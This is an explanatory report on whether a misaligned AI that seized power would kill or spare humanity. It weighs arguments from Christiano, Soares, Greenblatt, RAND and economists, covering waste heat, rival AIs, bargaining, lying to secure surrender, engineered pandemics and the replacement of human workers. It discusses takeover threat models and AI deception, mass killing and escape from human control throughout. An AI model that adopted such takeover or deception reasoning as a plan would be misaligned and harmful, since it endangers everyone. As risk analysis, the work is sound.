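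Solar power would limit the heating but not prevent it. Panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected, as Balbi and Lingam point out in Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*. If panels absorbed all the light that Earth now reflects, the formula above gives a rise of about 27°C. The limit for panels on the ground is lower, because clouds reflect much of that light before it reaches them. To boil the surface, an AI would need another source, such as nuclear fusion or power beamed from space.

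The AI could avoid most of this by moving its growing industry off the planet, where machines can radiate their heat directly into space. Keeping the Earth cool would then mean another delay, while the AI limits its industry on Earth and builds up elsewhere. If its economy doubles every year and the move sets it back by one doubling, it loses a year. That is longer than the month that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind, but the AI would still lose only one part in five billion by waiting a year, and no more than a billionth by waiting five.

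### A low price and no reason to pay it

Yudkowsky made the $77 comparison to answer people who believe that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can easily afford it. Even if he gave money away at random, his fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that.

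Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and let *w* be the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. The AI spares people if *w* is greater than *c*. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so it would not spare them even if *c* were only a trillionth.

Christiano's objection is about an AI for which *w* is slightly above zero. If sparing people means a month's delay, *c* is one part in 60 billion, and an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human survival would accept a loss sixty times that size. Tiny preferences therefore matter far more than the resources an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano notes that this also holds for hostile preferences. An AI that slightly preferred people dead would kill them even if it gained nothing else.

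Little dispute remains about the logic. Yudkowsky says the Arnault example depends almost entirely on the words "if he wanted to", and he offers the 800-gigawatt figure to show how little an AI would need to keep people alive if it wanted to. Soares replied to his critics that his argument shows everyone will probably die only when combined with the claim that the AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He and Yudkowsky believe that claim, but Christiano doesn't.

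A tiny share of the reachable universe is still enormous, however, so whether a tiny reason to spare people is enough depends on how the AI weighs people against resources. In a reply to Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, one reader imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 unit and each star it uses for itself as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, and the reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion to save the people.

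On Ord's figures, the AI would hardly slow down. His lower estimate is that 10<sup>21</sup> stars are within reach, so a yearly loss of one part in five billion is more than 6,000 stars a second. At that rate, the AI would lose eight million stars in about twenty minutes of delay. An AI that reserves a fixed share of everything for people would accept a month's delay, but one that gives each life a fixed value might not, even if it valued a life far more than most things on Earth.

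### When survival stops being cheap

Estimates that an AI would give up little by leaving people alive also assume that it is patient, has no competitors and can act on its smallest preferences. Greenblatt lists ways each assumption could fail, and Christiano adds that an AI might want Earth in particular, perhaps as the site of a giant datacentre. Such an AI could not make up for losing Earth by taking an asteroid.

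An AI willing to spend resources on keeping people alive might still never get round to doing so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to the rest of what they do, because each one takes attention and planning. He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to look after such details. Intelligence probably helps too, since keeping people alive is an obvious option that a superintelligence would not overlook.

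An AI would lose much more by leaving people alive if it were impatient. The figure of one part in 60 billion applies to an AI that cares as much about a galaxy it will reach in ten billion years as about something it could have tomorrow. If it instead valued results 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay to all its plans would lose it about 0.08% of their value, roughly fifty million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt roughly counts an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than a millionth from a month's delay. An AI would lose a millionth if it valued results 58,000 years away half as much as results today, which would still make it far more patient than any human institution.

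Nobody knows what discount rate, if any, a misaligned superintelligence would have. Greenblatt argues that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover, especially if most of the value had been lost by the time it won, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. Impatient AIs should therefore be rarer among those that take over than among misaligned AIs in general. But the discount rate that counts as impatient here is so low that many AIs might exceed it without being impatient in the ordinary sense.

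Rivalry between AIs can make survival expensive even for a patient one. If a single AI pauses for a month, almost everything it wanted will still be there afterwards. If one of two rivals pauses, the other can take what it would have taken. Suppose two AIs start level, each doubles its industry every *T*, and each keeps whatever it claims first. If one of them stops for a time *t* to protect people, its share of the total falls from a half to

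1 / (1 + 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>).

If an AI and an equally matched rival both double yearly, pausing for a month cuts the AI's share from 50% to 48.6%. That is more than a billion times the proportion that a lone, patient AI would lose. With monthly doublings the share falls to a third, and with weekly doublings to about 5%. An AI could sincerely care about people and still refuse to accept such a loss.

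The rivals could avoid the loss by agreeing to hold back, and Greenblatt counts a race as a danger only if they can't coordinate. In *AI 2027*, the two leading AIs coordinate and build a common successor, but people die anyway because neither AI cares about them.

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs that each have to develop fast or seize resources to win. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, a patient AI would still give up little by leaving people alive, and his argument from energy depends almost entirely on the AI not caring about people at all.

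## Killing to win power or to keep it

An AI might also kill people on purpose, to win power or to keep it. A tiny preference for human survival gives people much less protection from this than from industrial expansion. Suppose killing a billion people would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. That extra percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything the AI hopes to gain. If the AI would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, it would gain ten million times that much by killing them. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, likewise thinks that an extremely small motivation to keep people alive would probably do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself. An AI could therefore kill billions of people to win and then use some of its resources to keep the rest alive.

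Whether the killing ends in extinction depends on how many deaths would serve the AI's purpose and whether it can kill everyone.

### Removing opponents

Paul Christiano writes in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict with humanity, especially if the AI is fairly weak. A weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats, or killing people might be its only way to make sure they were harmless. Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would be less confident of winning otherwise. He thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people.

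Threats only work on living people, and a conqueror rarely has to kill most of a population to defeat it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) gives the example of Rotterdam. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in the city, or about 0.01% of the country's population. The share stays below 0.1% even if we include the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the raid. At the Rotterdam ratio, an AI could subdue today's world by killing about a million people.

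The Dutch, however, expected to live under occupation. People who thought an AI would kill them whatever they did would have no reason to surrender, so an AI that wanted an easy victory would have to convince them, perhaps by lying, that they would survive.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that most conflicts don't end in war at all, because war is wasteful. He uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. An AI and humanity both want the same pot of resources. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the AI a share *a* of the pot and humanity a share *h*. If the AI fights, it can expect to end up with *p* − *a*. If humanity fights, it can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Both sides therefore do better with any deal that gives the AI a share between

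*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*.

If the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, the AI should accept a deal that gives it 60%, and people should be willing to concede up to 80%.

A deal can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, but people put its chance at 50%. The AI won't accept a share below 80%, and people won't concede one above 60%. Goldstein expects mistakes like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war against an AI. A deal can also fail because the AI is getting stronger. It can't credibly promise to keep to this year's terms next year, so people have a reason to fight early, and the AI has a reason to strike before they do.

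Goldstein's third cause of war, the lack of an obvious limit that both sides could respect, also affects how many people would die. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither. The two sides might find another limit, such as the AI sparing cities if humans spare datacentres, though nobody has tried such an arrangement.

Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. If an AI is almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than everything. People might then surrender without a battle, but they would have nothing left to bargain with.

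Killing people indiscriminately would also deprive the AI of human helpers. Greenblatt notes that an AI might want to keep human allies for a transitional period. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people, or manipulate the media until few people resisted. An AI that has to remove its opponents has a reason to kill some people, and perhaps most if it can't tell who is dangerous. It has little reason to hunt down the last few in remote places, because they couldn't threaten it once it had beaten everyone else.

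### The fear of a second superintelligence

Nate Soares thinks people would remain dangerous even after losing to an AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but a second superintelligence could be a real problem for it. He thinks the AI would probably find it easier to kill everyone than to protect all its infrastructure from whatever people built next, or to monitor people who were constantly trying to evade the monitoring.

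In Fearon's model, the problem is that people can't make a binding promise. Even if every government promised never to build another AI, they could not guarantee that every laboratory and later generation would comply, so the AI would have to enforce the promise itself.

One commenter under Soares's post replied that, for enforcement, the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that the same police could run people's housing and equipment. The commenter thought this would take little energy compared with what human bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, or 50 kilowatts for each of eight billion people. That is 500 times the power a human body uses, so the estimate looks reasonable for an AI that controls the Sun's output.

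An AI that had just taken power would not yet be able to harness the Sun's output. The world's current power supply is about 2.5 kilowatts per person, so policing everyone at 50 kilowatts per person would take twenty times as much. But the AI could stop most attempts to build a rival without watching everyone. Training the most capable AI systems takes specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories, and datacentres that can use as much power as a city. The AI could seize those factories and datacentres. That need not kill anyone, but if it took away ordinary computers too, many people would die as hospitals and food distribution broke down.

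The AI has a reason to kill people who could build a rival, and perhaps most people if it can't work out who they are. It would have a reason to kill everyone if any surviving group could one day build a superintelligence and guarding them all would take more resources than killing them. A village without electricity won't build one for a very long time, and by then the AI should have enough resources to guard it.

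For an indifferent AI, Soares's argument still works. Such an AI would choose whichever option used fewer resources, and it would have to kill people only once but guard them for as long as they existed. The commenter's reply matters for an AI with slight concern for people. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security. If serious trouble meant losing everything, the expected loss would be less than a billionth of that, which is less than the AI would lose by delaying its expansion into space for five years.

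### War between AIs

Although police can protect an AI against people, people could still die in a war between AIs, which Christiano considers the most likely cause of human death after a takeover. An AI at war could hardly slow down to spare people without risking defeat, and it might also take their land or power stations. People who worked for one side could become targets for the other.

The number of deaths would depend partly on how long the rivals kept racing. If the AIs doubled their industry every year and the war ended after two years, the waste heat would barely warm the planet. If they doubled it every month, after fourteen months the waste heat would be more than enough to boil water at the surface, which could kill everyone even if neither AI wanted them dead. The weapons could kill many people well before that. Even a short war would give the AIs a reason to kill some people,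 but neither would need to hunt down survivors who weren't helping its enemy.

Commenters under Soares's post disagreed about whether one AI would quickly pull ahead of the rest, as he expects. One commenter expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in less than six months, but still found it plausible that several groups would be competing, with a probability of no more than 80%.

Even rivals of equal strength might not fight, since war is as wasteful for AIs as for people. One commenter thought they could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Such a peace would remove one cause of human deaths but give people no share in the settlement. Another commenter saw no reason why AIs should find it easier to coordinate than people do. A third compared AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered much of the world.

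Christiano gives no separate probability for a war. His ranking makes sense if several AIs of similar strength exist and can't reach an agreement. If one AI quickly pulls ahead, war between AIs is a minor risk.

### Takeovers that fail

AIs that never gain power could also kill people. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects that failed attempts on the way to a takeover could kill many, particularly if there are many different rogue AIs. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. If each of twenty AIs independently had a 5% chance of being in that position, the chance that at least one of them was would be

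1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

Twenty copies of the same model would probably have much the same goals, so they would not be independent. The chance for the group as a whole could stay close to 5%.

An AI that kills only to cause confusion or weaken its enemies would not need to kill everyone. It might kill on the scale of the Second World War, in which about 3% of the world's population died. That share today would be about 250 million people. Even three successive attempts that each killed 30% of the people then alive would leave 34% of today's population, or about 2.7 billion people.

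One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that in many futures where an AI can kill everyone, a weaker AI will already have tried and failed. Survivors might then restrict AI, which would make a later takeover less likely. But with fewer people and damaged institutions, they might also be less able to withstand one. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### RAND's study of extinction

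In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI could kill everyone. The report leaves aside whether an AI would try, and it counts only the death of every human as extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

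They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change.

They didn't think nuclear weapons would be enough to kill everyone. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive.

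The team took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Killing 99.9999% would still leave about 8,000. These figures also assume that the disease reaches everyone. If 1% of people escaped infection, 80 million would live however deadly it was. Vermeer's team thought an AI might come close to killing everyone it reached, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find some other way to kill them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict that the team could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

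The team concluded that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if someone produced enough of them. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it. The study is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis, and Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone.

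According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team did not think any of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident. It also thought that if an AI used a disease to kill most people now, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down, and the AI would stop working before it could reach the survivors.

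The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the three dangers RAND examined, which people already know about. One commenter replied that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and asked the critics for a concrete example of another way to cause extinction. Waste heat from industrial expansion is one example, and it wouldn't require an AI that wanted people dead. RAND's conclusion that extinction has to be intentional therefore holds for the three dangers but not in general.

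The Observatory also objected that RAND imagined an AI that has to kill everyone while people still run the world. An AI could instead take control first, with far fewer deaths, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The commenter complained that this moved the goalposts, since taking over doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. That is true of the weapons, but an AI in full control could follow a nuclear war or a pandemic with years of searching for survivors. It would already control the physical systems on RAND's list, and it would no longer need to hide or persuade anyone. The remaining questions would be whether it aimed to cause extinction and whether it could manage without people.

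### What happens to the survivors

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* discusses a common argument against expecting extinction, which forecasters raised in a tournament on existential risk. Many people live in remote and harsh places. An AI that struck the cities might leave these people alone, because they would be no threat unless they started rebuilding civilisation.

AISafety.info replies that anyone who survived the original attack would then have to live alongside the AI. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius, and some people may be immune to a disease, but a machine civilisation can keep growing. It might cover the land with factories, overheat the planet or take the sunlight. This expansion would then kill the survivors, even if the AI never took any notice of them.

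A small group of survivors might have some time first. If the AI's industry survived the war intact and its power supply doubled every year, it would take about a decade to warm the planet by 10°C. If the war left it with a thousandth of today's power supply, it would need about ten more doublings, or another decade. The survivors could do very little to slow it down in either case.

This reply works only if the AI can keep its industry going without people. If RAND is right about the effects of a pandemic today, the AI's machines would stop and the survivors would have the planet to themselves. The AI's industry would also have to keep growing until the growth killed people. AISafety.info accepts that people could survive if the AI cared about them a little, perhaps because of a deal.

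An AI that had killed billions to win might still care slightly about the survivors. It might have refused to risk the takeover for their sake, yet be willing to delay part of its expansion once it was safe. If it had to keep the whole planet cool, the delay would be about as long whether few or many people had survived. Sheltering a few thousand people, however, would be easier than sheltering eight billion.

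### When the need and the ability coincide

A weak AI has the strongest reason to kill people on a large scale, because it can't be sure of beating or controlling them. It is also the least likely to be able to reach every island and bunker, or to keep its own power stations running after most engineers have died. An AI strong enough to do those things could probably police everyone with a tiny share of its resources. If it cares even slightly about people, extinction is therefore less likely than mass death. An indifferent AI would still kill people to save the resources needed to guard them.

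An AI could also gain the ability to kill everyone before it could guard them, since killing people may require less skill than keeping them alive and under control. An AI with enough robots to run its own industry might therefore still fear a revolt. If its power was growing quickly, it might have to wait only a few weeks before it could police people better, but it would have to believe it could survive those weeks. Greenblatt thinks an AI without complete dominance might improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people.

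A war between superintelligences is harder to escape, because growing stronger than people doesn't make either one safe from the other. Each may be able to kill everyone on Earth, but unable to spare the resources to guard them while the other is attacking, even if it could do so without an enemy. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* first thought it unlikely that a conflict between AIs and people would kill more than 99% of humanity, then changed this to "unclear". If two AIs were also fighting each other, people's survival could depend on how soon the AIs made peace.

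## How far an AI would need people or gain from them

An AI that had just seized power might still depend on people to maintain its infrastructure, as RAND's team expected. In that case, even an AI indifferent to people would have a reason to keep some of them alive for as long as it needed their work.

### Running the world without people

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin points out that an AI without robots could kill everyone if it didn't mind destroying itself, or could rule by making people work for it. But to kill everyone and stay in power, it would need machines that build and repair one another without human help. He imagines an AI that takes over one country through human puppets, spends about a year having robots build more robots, and then attacks everyone else with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons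 and drones. He expects chip factories to be the main difficulty. The robot economy would also have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, which would be hard to hide. An AI that had already taken over the world would still have to build that economy, though it would no longer need to hide it.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely with no humans alive. She writes that their robots would have to maintain power stations and datacentres, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines. For the population to grow, they would also have to build new datacentres and power stations.

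AI Impacts puts the lifetime of an AI's processors at about five to seven years and calls killing everyone "suicide" for an AI that can't replace them. That may be too strong, because chips might last much longer if the AI kept them cool and clean, and it could take hundreds of millions of spares from abandoned homes and datacentres. With solar panels and a few robots that could repair each other, some copies of the AI might survive long enough to rebuild an industry slowly. But the AI would be risking its own survival, which it could avoid by keeping the engineers alive.

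In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about robots. Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots, but these do little useful work. Cotra suspects that they are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so smarter AI would solve most of the problem. Lee doubts that any robot hand comes close to a human one. He also stresses wear, because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week costs too much to keep running, whereas a human body can work for decades.

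Lee also argues that some of the knowledge an AI would need has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies can make money by training AIs on those tasks, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

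Both forecasts concern an economy that people still run. After a takeover, a superintelligence could set the whole human workforce to building robots, without waiting for regulators or for each robot to turn a profit. It would still have to build the 100 million to a billion robots that Lee has in mind. Starting from 10,000, a stock that doubled every year would pass 100 million after 14 years and a billion after 17. If it doubled every month, it would pass a billion in less than a year and a half.

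An AI could do without most people long before it could do without everyone. Lee agrees that an AI might run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, and that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks it plausible that an AI with millions of robots would need only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number is far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. For example, an AI that needed a resource from a mine in Chile would need someone at that mine.

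Forty million workers would be 0.5% of the people now alive, though they would need others to feed and care for them. An AI that depended on people could therefore still kill most of them. Its dependence would prevent extinction only until robots could replace the workers, and it could order people to build those robots.

### Butler's hope and the coevolution model

The idea that machines would treat people well because they needed them is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler supposed that "the machines will treat us kindly" in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He reasoned that they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. That comparison is not very reassuring, because people keep billions of chickens and kill most of them young. In the same letter, which Pessimists Archive reprints in *A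 Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, Butler still called for "war to the death" against every machine.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's idea into a mathematical model. Families of AI copies multiply at different rates, and the behaviour that makes a family grow fastest becomes the most common, without any planning or gratitude on the AIs' part. Each copy can put all its resources into making more copies, or it can spend a share *c* of them on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", whatever the AI's goals are.

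Helping people slows the growth of a family of AI copies in normal times. However, the copies share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them, and they then need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore copies that have helped them, helping makes the family more likely to recover.

Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each generation of AIs, and let *a* be the AIs' capacity to restore themselves as a fraction of people's capacity to restore them. Suppose people always recognise which copies have helped and give no other reward. Natural selection then favours families in which the share of copies helping people is

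*p* / *c* − (1 − *p*)*a*,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, the share is 20% for AIs that can't restore themselves at all. It falls to about 10% when *a* is 0.1 and reaches zero when *a* is about 0.2. So in this example AIs stop helping people when they are only a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are.

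AIs could become less dependent on people in two ways. They could invest in restoring themselves, and once this protected them more than spending the same resources on helping people, selection would switch to it completely. They could also become too numerous for people to repair them all, so each copy would gain less from human help even if its ability to restore itself hadn't improved.

People might also stop rewarding the helpful AIs. Checking how an AI has behaved takes effort, while everyone benefits from the good behaviour that checking encourages. In the model, people who don't check grow in number faster than those who do, unless the checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves.

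Lo and Zhao then assume that copies serving only themselves harm human population growth, and that the harm increases as AIs outnumber people. If the AIs can outgrow people without human repairs and too few of the AIs help people, the human population declines towards zero. In the model, an AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives people to extinction, provided people's repair capacity shrinks as their numbers fall. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroys more of the AIs, and people recover.

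In cases between these, chance can determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, AIs became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions and warn against reading them as forecasts. The model also fits a takeover badly because the people in it are free to refuse repairs, whereas an AI in power could force them to work. On the other hand, an AI that can plan could work out that it needs the people who repair it, without natural selection.

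### Taxing people instead of robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers an AI that is indifferent to people and can take whatever it wants by force. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own and produce the zinc. Thompson argues that the AI would still leave people enough to live on. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a dictator who expects to stay in power loses future income by ruining his subjects.

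Suppose the AI can steal everything people have produced, which is worth *S*. People then have little reason to produce more, so in each later period it can steal only *s*. Alternatively, it can take a tax worth *T* in every period and leave people enough to keep producing, where *T* is less than *S* but more than *s*. Let *d* be the AI's discount factor, meaning how much it values one unit of income in the next period compared with one unit now. Taxing for ever is worth

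*T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … = *T* / (1 − *d*),

while stealing is worth *S* + *sd* / (1 − *d*). Taxing is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 10 and *s* is 1, the AI taxes people when *d* is at least 90/99, or about 0.91. If each period is a year, it has to value next year's income at least 91% as much as this year's.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. A long life doesn't by itself make an AI care about the distant future, but the 91% threshold doesn't require much patience. He adds that designers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals may get an AI that robs people instead of taxing them.

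The tax could leave people very badly off. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these increased output. Such an owner would have no reason to keep anyone whose work is worth less than their upkeep.

He also considers several equally strong AIs that each control a territory. If one of them steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The first AI then earns only *s* in later periods, so a patient AI takes a moderate share to keep people from leaving. The condition is the same as for taxation. Thompson points out that this protection fails if people can't move or the AIs agree not to compete. It would also be weak if the AIs were fighting over the territory itself.

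Thompson's hardest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no future tax income to protect. People can respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI would then gain too little from stealing to justify the effort, but it could pay in advance for goods that people haven't made yet. If the goods are worth *E* on delivery, and the AI could get *I* by ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere, it pays when the discounted value of *E* is at least *I*. If *E* is 10 and *I* is 8, the AI pays if it values goods delivered later at least 80% as much as goods now. Thompson adapts the argument from work on traders in precolonial west central Africa, who protected themselves from bandits by keeping few goods on hand and trading on credit.

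An AI that wanted the land people live on would gain by taking it, however little those people produced. The land already exists, so they can't withhold it the way they can refuse to mine zinc. The AI might also force them to work, as in Thompson's own slavery case.

Thompson concludes that people do worst only if they can neither punish nor escape the AI and it is short-sighted.

### Replacing people with machines

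In Thompson's model, the AI can trade, steal or tax, but it can't build machines to do people's work. This report adds that option to show how much his result depends on leaving it out.

Let the AI pay *K* now to replace people with machines, which then bring in *R* in every later period. Replacement is worth

−*K* + *Rd* / (1 − *d*).

Keep the earlier numbers and set *K* at 50 and *R* at 12, so that the machines bring in slightly more than the tax.

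| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 109 | 100 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 119 | 200 | 178 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 1,000 | 1,138 |

At 0.90, taxing beats replacement by 100 to 58, although this AI is just impatient enough to prefer stealing. At 0.95 it taxes people, as Thompson expects. At 0.99 it replaces them, because it is willing to wait for the machines to pay for themselves. The switch from taxing to replacement comes when *d* passes

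(*T* + *K*) / (*R* + *K*) = 60/62 ≈ 0.97.

Patience protects people only up to a point, and an AI that is patient beyond that point gets rid of its human workforce. But a more patient AI is also more willing to delay its expansion for people's sake, because it loses less by waiting.

Even these figures understate what an AI could gain by replacing people. An AI that no longer needed their future work could steal everything they had and also build the machines, which would add 100 to each figure in the last column. Replacement would then have the highest figure in every row.

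The result depends on *R* being larger than *T*. If machines brought in less than the tax on people, an AI that had to choose between the two would never replace people, however patient it was. An AI that did replace people wouldn't have to kill them, but it would lose its economic reason to keep them alive, so an indifferent AI would spare them only if they were not in its way.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that doesn't rely on people for anything. He expects it to have little reason to steal from them and suggests that they could pay it to limit any damage its industry does to them. People would want to pay more as the damage grew, but that wouldn't give them anything the AI couldn't make for itself.

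### Comparative advantage and the horse

Thompson argues that replacing people with machines might not be worthwhile, even for a superintelligence that was better than people at everything. Its computing power might be worth more in designing spacecraft than in making zinc, in which case it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817.

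In his article for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Each country still ends up with 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, for less work, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

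Both countries gain if Sylvania trades Freedonia a hotdog for 2 buns, because in the time it takes to make a hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but points out that it only compares trade with no trade. The Sylvanians survive in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether Freedonia would gain more by taking their land. He observes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' work wasn't necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land. An AI could likewise gain from trading with people but gain more from using the resources they need to live.

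For an AI to gain more from keeping a person alive than from using their farmland for solar power, the person would have to be more useful to it than roughly 80 kilowatts running its own machines. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and sunlight delivers about 200 watts to each square metre, averaged over day and night. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20% could therefore produce 80 kilowatts on that land, which is 800 times the power a human body uses.

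The AI wouldn't face that choice at first, because it could cover deserts with solar panels before it touched a farm. But Thompson's point about valuable computing power also gets weaker as the AI grows. If a machine that makes zinc takes few resources to build, the AI only has to supply those resources and doesn't have to take any computing power away from spacecraft design.

Yudkowsky compares people with horses after the arrival of the car. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was often no longer worth the hay they ate, and many went to the glue factory. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses survived partly because many people like them and pay for their upkeep, and partly because ranches still used them for work that cars did poorly. An AI with good enough robots might have no such use for people.

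### Cooperation, avoidance and the gap in power

A more hopeful argument, from biology and game theory, is that creatures with conflicting aims rarely wipe each other out. Some cooperate, as people do with bees. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves mostly hunt rodents instead. Others avoid each other because fighting isn't worth it. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and rival gangs often divide a city rather than fight over all of it. In most cases the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

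One objection is that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than any animal. People who argue this way reply that greater ability makes it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. People might hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job, and an AI would have no trouble talking to people. They conclude that more power gives no reason to expect destruction to become more common relative to the alternatives.

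But greater power doesn't affect all the options equally. Gangs avoid war because both sides would suffer, and as one side grows stronger it has less to fear. Cooperation depends on the weaker side doing something that the stronger side can't do more efficiently. Farmers need bees because they have no good substitute, but an AI could design substitutes for people.

Counting the relationships that exist today is also misleading, since it leaves out species that have already disappeared. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival. Most of the peaceful cases involve species that hardly compete. People don't farm the open sea, so they lose nothing by ignoring plankton. An AI in the middle of an industrial expansion would be more like people who want to turn a forest into farmland, where the animals can die out even though nobody wishes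 them harm.

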